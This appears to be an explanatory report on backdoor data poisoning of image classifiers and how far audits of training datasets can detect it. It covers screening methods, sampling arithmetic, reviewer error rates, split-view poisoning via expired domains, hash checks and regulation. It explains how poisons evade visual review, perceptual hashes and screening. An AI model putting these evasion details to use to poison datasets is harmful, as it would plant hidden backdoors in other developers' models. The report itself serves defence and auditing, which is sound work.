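A successful backdoor has to be strong in this sense. Suppose the output for triggered pictures with the attacker's label is −4 with no poisoned pictures and 6 with 100 of them. The average gain is 0.1 per picture, so the strength must be at least 0.1 for some value of *k*. An equally common feature that was stronger would make a better trigger than the attacker's own, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to flag the weaker one first.

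The method measures strength without knowing the trigger. It uses 100,000 small models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to estimate how much each training picture raises or lowers a model's output for every other picture. Mislabelled pictures with the same red square should strongly support one another, because each makes it easier to learn the label of the rest. The method searches for groups of pictures that support one another unusually strongly, then deletes the pictures that appear in such groups most often, usually 10% of the training set.

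The eight tests of this screening and retraining covered four dirty-label and four clean-label attacks. After retraining, accuracy on triggered pictures was between 83% and 85% in every test, including those where activation clustering and spectral signatures had failed. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

The assumption did not always hold. In one test with wrong labels and a 5% poison rate, each random half of the data contained so many poisoned pictures that adding more made no difference. The feature's measured strength was therefore close to zero, and it separated poisoned from clean pictures with an AUC of only 0.61. The AUC rose to 0.99 when the researchers trained each model on 30% of the data instead of half. A defender who doesn't know the poison rate would have to try several subset sizes and train many models for each.

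An older method in the comparison, inverse self-paced learning, is based on the assumption that poisoned pictures don't help a model classify clean ones. It restored accuracy on triggered pictures to at least 82% in seven of the eight tests. In the eighth, where the attacker put a plain trigger on correctly labelled pictures, accuracy reached only 71.3%. A correctly labelled picture of a bird can help a model recognise birds even if it contains a trigger, so the assumption is less likely to hold for clean-label attacks.

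Khaddaj and colleagues did not test their method on hidden-trigger attacks, and its assumption doesn't directly apply to them. The researchers measure a trigger's strength from the training pictures that contain it, but in a hidden-trigger attack no training picture contains the trigger. The poisoned pictures might still support one another through features they share. But they are also ordinary pictures of the target class, so it is unclear whether they would support one another more strongly than other similar pictures do.

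## What an audit of a training dataset can and cannot establish

An audit of a training set may well find no attack. How far that result can be trusted depends on how many images the auditors examined, how many poisoned ones they would have recognised, and whether the developer trains on the same files.

### How many images to look at

Suppose someone has poisoned 0.05% of a training set, about the rate in the ImageNet experiment by Subramanya and colleagues. Each image that an auditor draws at random has a 99.95% chance of being clean. The chance that *n* images are all clean is 0.9995ⁿ, which falls to 5% at 5,990 images. The auditor therefore has to draw about 6,000 images for a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned one. For any low poison rate *p*, the number is:

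$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

The formula also shows how much an auditor can conclude from finding no poisoned images. If the auditor finds none in a random sample of 6,000, the poison rate is probably below 3/6,000, or 0.05%. A set of 1.28 million images could still contain about 640 poisoned ones. This conclusion assumes that the auditor would have recognised any poisoned image in the sample.

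Some attacks work at much lower rates. Chen and colleagues added about 50 images to some 600,000, so an auditor would have to draw about 36,000. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues simulated an attack on LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned web pictures, by replacing 1,000 pictures in their own copy. The attack made a model with a vision transformer misclassify one particular picture 60% of the time. At its poison rate of 0.00025%, an auditor would have to draw 1.2 million pictures. One person spending five seconds on each would need more than 1,600 hours, compared with about eight hours for 6,000 pictures.

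### Why most flagged images would be clean

In the human test by Nguyen and Tran, viewers recognised 61.4% of the warped traffic signs and wrongly flagged 17.4% of the clean ones. At these rates, reviewers who checked 10,000 images, 5 of them poisoned, would flag about 3 poisoned images and 1,740 clean ones. Only about one flagged image in 570 would be poisoned.

Bayes' rule shows where this number comes from:

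$$\text{odds after a flag}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{hit rate}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}=\frac{1}{1999}\times\frac{0.614}{0.174}\approx\frac{1}{567}$$

At a poison rate of 0.05%, the odds that an image is poisoned are 1 to 1,999, and a flag raises them by a factor of 3.5. Recognising more of the poisoned images would help little. Viewers in the same study found 91.3% of the visible patches and wrongly marked 6.1% of the clean signs, but even with those rates only one flag in about 135 would be right. Reducing false alarms would help more, but for half of the flags to be right with a hit rate of 61.4%, reviewers could wrongly mark only about one clean image in 3,300.

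Requiring several reviewers to agree would reduce false alarms but miss most of the poisoned images. Suppose six people judge every image independently, each with the error rates from the warping test. An image that all six flag would have about an even chance of being poisoned, but all six would flag only about 5% of the poisoned images. Real reviewers also make some of the same mistakes, since a sign that is naturally a little crooked could mislead all of them.

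Flags are much more useful if the flagged images have something in common, such as a yellow square in the same corner, but hidden-trigger poisons don't share such a mark.

### Rare targets are easier to miss

Half of the pictures in the warping test were altered. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

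Trained professionals make the same kind of error. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory. The settings also differed in that the laboratory readers knew they were in a study, but the researchers argue that people should, if anything, be more motivated when they believe they are judging real patients.

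*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) is a meta-analysis of 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people become much more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, while *d′*, their ability to tell targets from other items, does not reliably change. The average shift towards caution was about 1.8 standard deviations, although the pattern of results suggests that small studies exaggerate it. The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Auditors usually don't get such feedback, so the shift might be smaller for them.

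The table shows how the results of the reviewers from the warping test, whose *d′* was 1.23, would change if they were more cautious. It assumes that *d′* stays the same and the poison rate is 0.05%. The last column gives the number of images they would have to look at for a 95% chance of flagging at least one poisoned image.

| Clean images flagged | Poisoned images flagged | Flags that are right | Images to look at |
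|---|---|---|---|
| 17.4% | 61.4% | 1 in 570 | 9,800 |
| 1% | 14% | 1 in 150 | 44,000 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 1 in 65 | 190,000 |

Reviewers who are cautious about flagging images waste less time on false alarms, but they miss most of the poisoned images. If they flag almost nothing, that is weak evidence that the dataset is clean.

Most of the studies in the meta-analysis used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, far more often than poisoned images would. Mitroff and Biggs studied rarer targets in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2013), using millions of searches from a mobile game in which players look for forbidden items in X-ray pictures of luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The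 27% can't be applied directly to poisoned images, because players aren't trained auditors and the game contained many kinds of forbidden item with different frequencies.

People don't always miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect, even in beginners, and suggests its task may have been too easy. Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 people and attributes the misses mainly to lapses of attention. If this is right, shorter sessions and regular breaks might help auditors.

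### Planting known examples among the images

Auditors can test how well their reviewers detect poisoned images by mixing known ones into the sample. Airports test their screeners in a similar way. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that many countries require a system that projects pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices them.

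Planted examples can also help reviewers find more of what they are looking for. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among L shapes, with a T in 10% of the displays. When they added 50 displays with feedback, 25 to 50 of which contained a T, the students found more of the other Ts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In another experiment, the students looked for both a T and an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted displays. Reviewers who practise on yellow squares may therefore get better at finding yellow squares but not warped pictures. The evidence for a benefit is mixed, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

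Measuring the reviewers' hit rate with planted images is useful even if the reviewers don't improve. If they find 40 of 50 planted images, their hit rate for that kind of poison is probably between 67% and 89%. If they find none, it is probably below 6%, and checking more images would help very little. An auditor can use the measured hit rate, *h*, to replace the estimate of 3/*n* with 3/(*hn*). With a hit rate of 61.4%, if reviewers found nothing among 6,000 images, the poison rate could still be about 0.08%, rather than 0.05%.

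The result applies only to attacks that resemble the planted images. Auditors also have to keep a list of those images and remove them all before anyone trains on the set.

### Looking at one class at a time

When a backdoor attack has a single target class, all its poisoned images carry that class's label, whether the label is right or wrong. If an attacker adds 600 poisoned images to an ImageNet class of 1,300, the poisoned images make up about 32% of the enlarged class. A random sample of eight images from that class then has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned image.

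Sampling eight images from each class saves no work if any class could be the target, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require 8,000 images, more than the random sample of 6,000. It saves work when auditors have reason to suspect a particular class, and the size of the class may give them one. No class in ImageNet originally has more than 1,300 training images, so one with 1,900 would stand out. An attacker could leave the size unchanged by replacing 600 existing images instead of adding new ones, but 46% of the class would then be poisoned.

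A flag is also more likely to be correct within a poisoned class. Reviewers with the rates from the warping test would flag about 368 of the 600 poisoned images and 226 of the 1,300 clean ones, so 62% of their flags would be correct. They would flag about 31 of every 100 images in this class, compared with about 17 of every 100 in a clean one, so the number of flags would itself be evidence of poisoning. An auditor would still have to allow for natural differences between classes, such as more glare in photographs of shiny objects.

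A visual audit doesn't help if reviewers can't see the alteration. At the hit and false-alarm rates that Wang and colleagues measured for their colour-reduction trigger, reviewers would flag about 48 of every 100 images in both classes. After a hidden-trigger attack on the class "iPod", eight random images would probably include two or three poisoned ones, but all eight would look like iPods to the auditor.

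Where the images came from can then be a better clue than how they look. If 600 of the 1,900 images came from one new contributor, the auditor could investigate that contributor instead of inspecting the images. But an attacker could spread the poisoned images over many accounts or websites, so a class with no dominant source could still be poisoned.

### Why a list of links is not a fixed dataset

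Many large image datasets are published only as lists of web addresses with captions, because sharing copies of the images would raise storage, privacy or copyright problems. Each user downloads the images separately, and an address can return a different image than it did when the list was made. An auditor and a developer may therefore have different images even if they use the same list.

Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for attacks that exploit this gap. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them, and a new owner can put different pictures at the old addresses. The researchers studied ten datasets and estimated that an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures, 40 times as many as in their simulated attack.

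For each dataset, researchers bought six expired domain names that had hosted its images, to see whether people still downloaded from them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They did not poison any, and their server answered every request with an error message.

Pictures at these addresses change often. Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M as released in November 2021 with a download from August 2022 and found that about 183 million pictures, or 45% of the collection, had changed noticeably. Most of these changes were probably harmless. They also looked for websites that had changed both owner and pictures. They found one in an older collection of about 3 million pictures, and it was showing advertisements. In a sample of a few thousand websites from LAION-400M, none looked malicious. This makes a large attack of this kind before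 August 2022 less likely, but the search didn't cover later downloads or sites outside the sample.

The captions stay the same when a picture changes, so a check of captions against pictures would miss any replacement that fits its caption.

### What file hashes can prove

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from every bit of a file. Changing a single pixel almost certainly gives a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. If the publisher of a dataset lists a hash for every image, a developer can recalculate the hashes after downloading and discard every file that doesn't match.

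A strict check that pictures have not changed stops split-view poisoning, but it also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized or saved in another format. It would have rejected all 183 million changed pictures in LAION-400M. Checking perceptual hashes, which stay the same or nearly the same after small changes, keeps more of these pictures. However, an attacker can alter a picture while preserving its perceptual hash. This makes the check particularly weak against clean-label attacks, whose changes are often small.

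Hashes also have to cover the right data, and developers have to check them. One version of LAION-5B came with hashes of each web address and caption, which can't show whether the image has changed. Two older face datasets had hashes of the images themselves, but almost none of the third-party download programs checked them.

According to a later revision of the paper, six of the ten collections now follow its recommendations for integrity checks, and the most popular download program can now support these checks. But three collections released after the paper first appeared had no cryptographic hashes.

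A matching hash proves only that a file has not changed since someone calculated the hash. If an attacker had already poisoned the picture by then, the poisoned file will match. Carlini and colleagues found that when the publishers of COYO-700M, a collection of about 750 million pictures, released their list in August 2022 after nearly a year of gathering it, at least 0.1% of the addresses already belonged to expired websites that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000 in total. The publisher should therefore calculate each hash from the file that the annotators or the captioning program used, not from a copy downloaded later.

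Storing a complete copy of a collection doesn't solve this problem either. Wikipedia, for example, publishes regular copies of its articles. If one captures a malicious edit, the edit stays in that copy even after a moderator corrects the live page. Carlini and colleagues recommend collecting pages in random order or waiting before including new edits, to give moderators time to correct them.

### What the other checks add

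An audit can combine these checks with others that have different blind spots. The table lists the steps together.

| Step | What it can reveal | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Label review | Wrong labels, including honest mistakes | Clean-label poisons |
| Near-duplicate search | Altered copies of pictures that the auditor also has | Poisons whose originals are unavailable |
| Source check | Many pictures in one class from the same new contributor | An attack spread over many sources |
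| Machine screening | Poisons with the trace that the method looks for | Poisons without that trace |
| Training and testing a trial model | A backdoor that reacts to the patterns tried | A trigger that nobody tried |
| Comparison with trusted images | Differences from images of known origin | Attacks that leave no measurable difference |
| File hashes | Changes since someone calculated the hashes | Earlier changes |
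| Provenance records | Who supplied each picture and who edited it | A false record or a careless supplier |

An auditor can search a dataset for near-duplicates, which are pictures that are almost identical. If an attacker made a poison by slightly altering a public photograph, the auditor might find the original and subtract one picture from the other to reveal the alteration. Compression and resizing also produce near-duplicates, so a match justifies a closer look but doesn't prove an attack.

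An audit's result can depend on the screening method. Nguyen and Tran applied spectral signatures to 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped CIFAR-10 images, and the scores of the two groups overlapped completely, but Cognitive Distillation detected the same kind of trigger well. Nguyen and Tran's attacker controlled the training, which may have helped hide the warped images. Still, a report that screening found nothing is of little use unless the auditor names the method and the attacks it can detect.

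An auditor needs to test more than a trial model's ordinary accuracy, which poisoning hardly changed in the ImageNet experiment. Some programs search the model for a small pattern that makes it assign many pictures to one class, but finding such a pattern doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Lukas and Kerschbaum describe a case in which an older method, Neural Cleanse, found a highly effective "trigger" for the "airplane" class, which nobody had poisoned. The pattern resembled an airplane. The results of testing a trial model also apply mainly to that model. A model with a different architecture, or one in which the developer trains more layers, may learn a backdoor that the trial model did not.

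Several detection and repair methods depend on a set of trusted images, such as the 31,000 or so that Lukas and Kerschbaum used for ImageNet. If an auditor drew that many at random from a dataset with a poison rate of 0.05%, about 15 would be poisoned. A random draw of 500 would have a 22% chance of including at least one poisoned image. People can't reliably remove such images by looking at them, so a developer has to choose trusted images by their origin. The developer could use photographs taken by its own staff or files from a source that few people can change.

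### What official guidance and law ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists attacks on AI systems and defences against them in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The 2025 edition covers both backdoor and clean-label poisoning, and lists defences such as cleaning the training data and inspecting the trained model. Following the document is voluntary, and it contains no test that a dataset has to pass.

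*AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by US security agencies and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, treats poisoned data as one of the main risks and describes split-view poisoning. It advises organisations to use reliable sources, record where data came from, check files with hashes and use digital signatures to confirm approved changes. Most of these measures concern a file's history, so they are useful against poisons that people can't see, but they don't establish that the file was clean when it first arrived.

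The EU AI Act makes some of these duties legally binding for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Article 10 requires suitable management of training data, including its collection, origin, labelling and cleaning, and the data must be as free of errors as possible. Article 10 doesn't mention poisoning, but Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to manipulate them, where appropriate with measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. These duties don't apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

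None of these texts specifies how many images an auditor should examine, which attacks a screening method must detect or what poison rate is acceptable. An organisation that follows all of them must still decide for itself what a sufficient audit is.

### How to word the result

No combination of these checks can establish that a dataset contains no backdoor. An auditor can defend a narrower claim about specific files, checks, attacks and poison rates. To measure how well a screening method works on a dataset, the auditor can add known poisoned images to a separate copy at a chosen rate and count how many the method finds.

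The following statement, with invented results, shows what such a report could say about a set the size of ImageNet:

> The auditors examined the copy of the dataset identified by the attached list of file hashes. They planted 50 images with a visible patch and 50 hidden-trigger poisons among 6,000 randomly chosen images. Reviewers found 46 of the planted patches, none of the hidden-trigger poisons and no other poisoned images. Visible patches are therefore unlikely to be in more than about 0.06% of the dataset, but the review provides no evidence about hidden-trigger poisons. Machine screening found no repeated patch in the dataset. In a trial on a separate copy with a poison rate of 0.05%, it found 95% of the images with a visible patch. The auditors did not test for warping, triggers spread over the whole image or attacks on a single target image.

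The 0.06% figure is based on reviewers catching 81% of poisoned images, the lower end of the likely range for reviewers who find 46 of 50. In a set of 1.28 million images, 0.06% is about 770 images, more than the 600 poisoned images that Subramanya and colleagues used. The human review alone would therefore not rule out an attack of that size, even with a visible patch. The reviewers would have had to look at about 8,000 images to rule it out.
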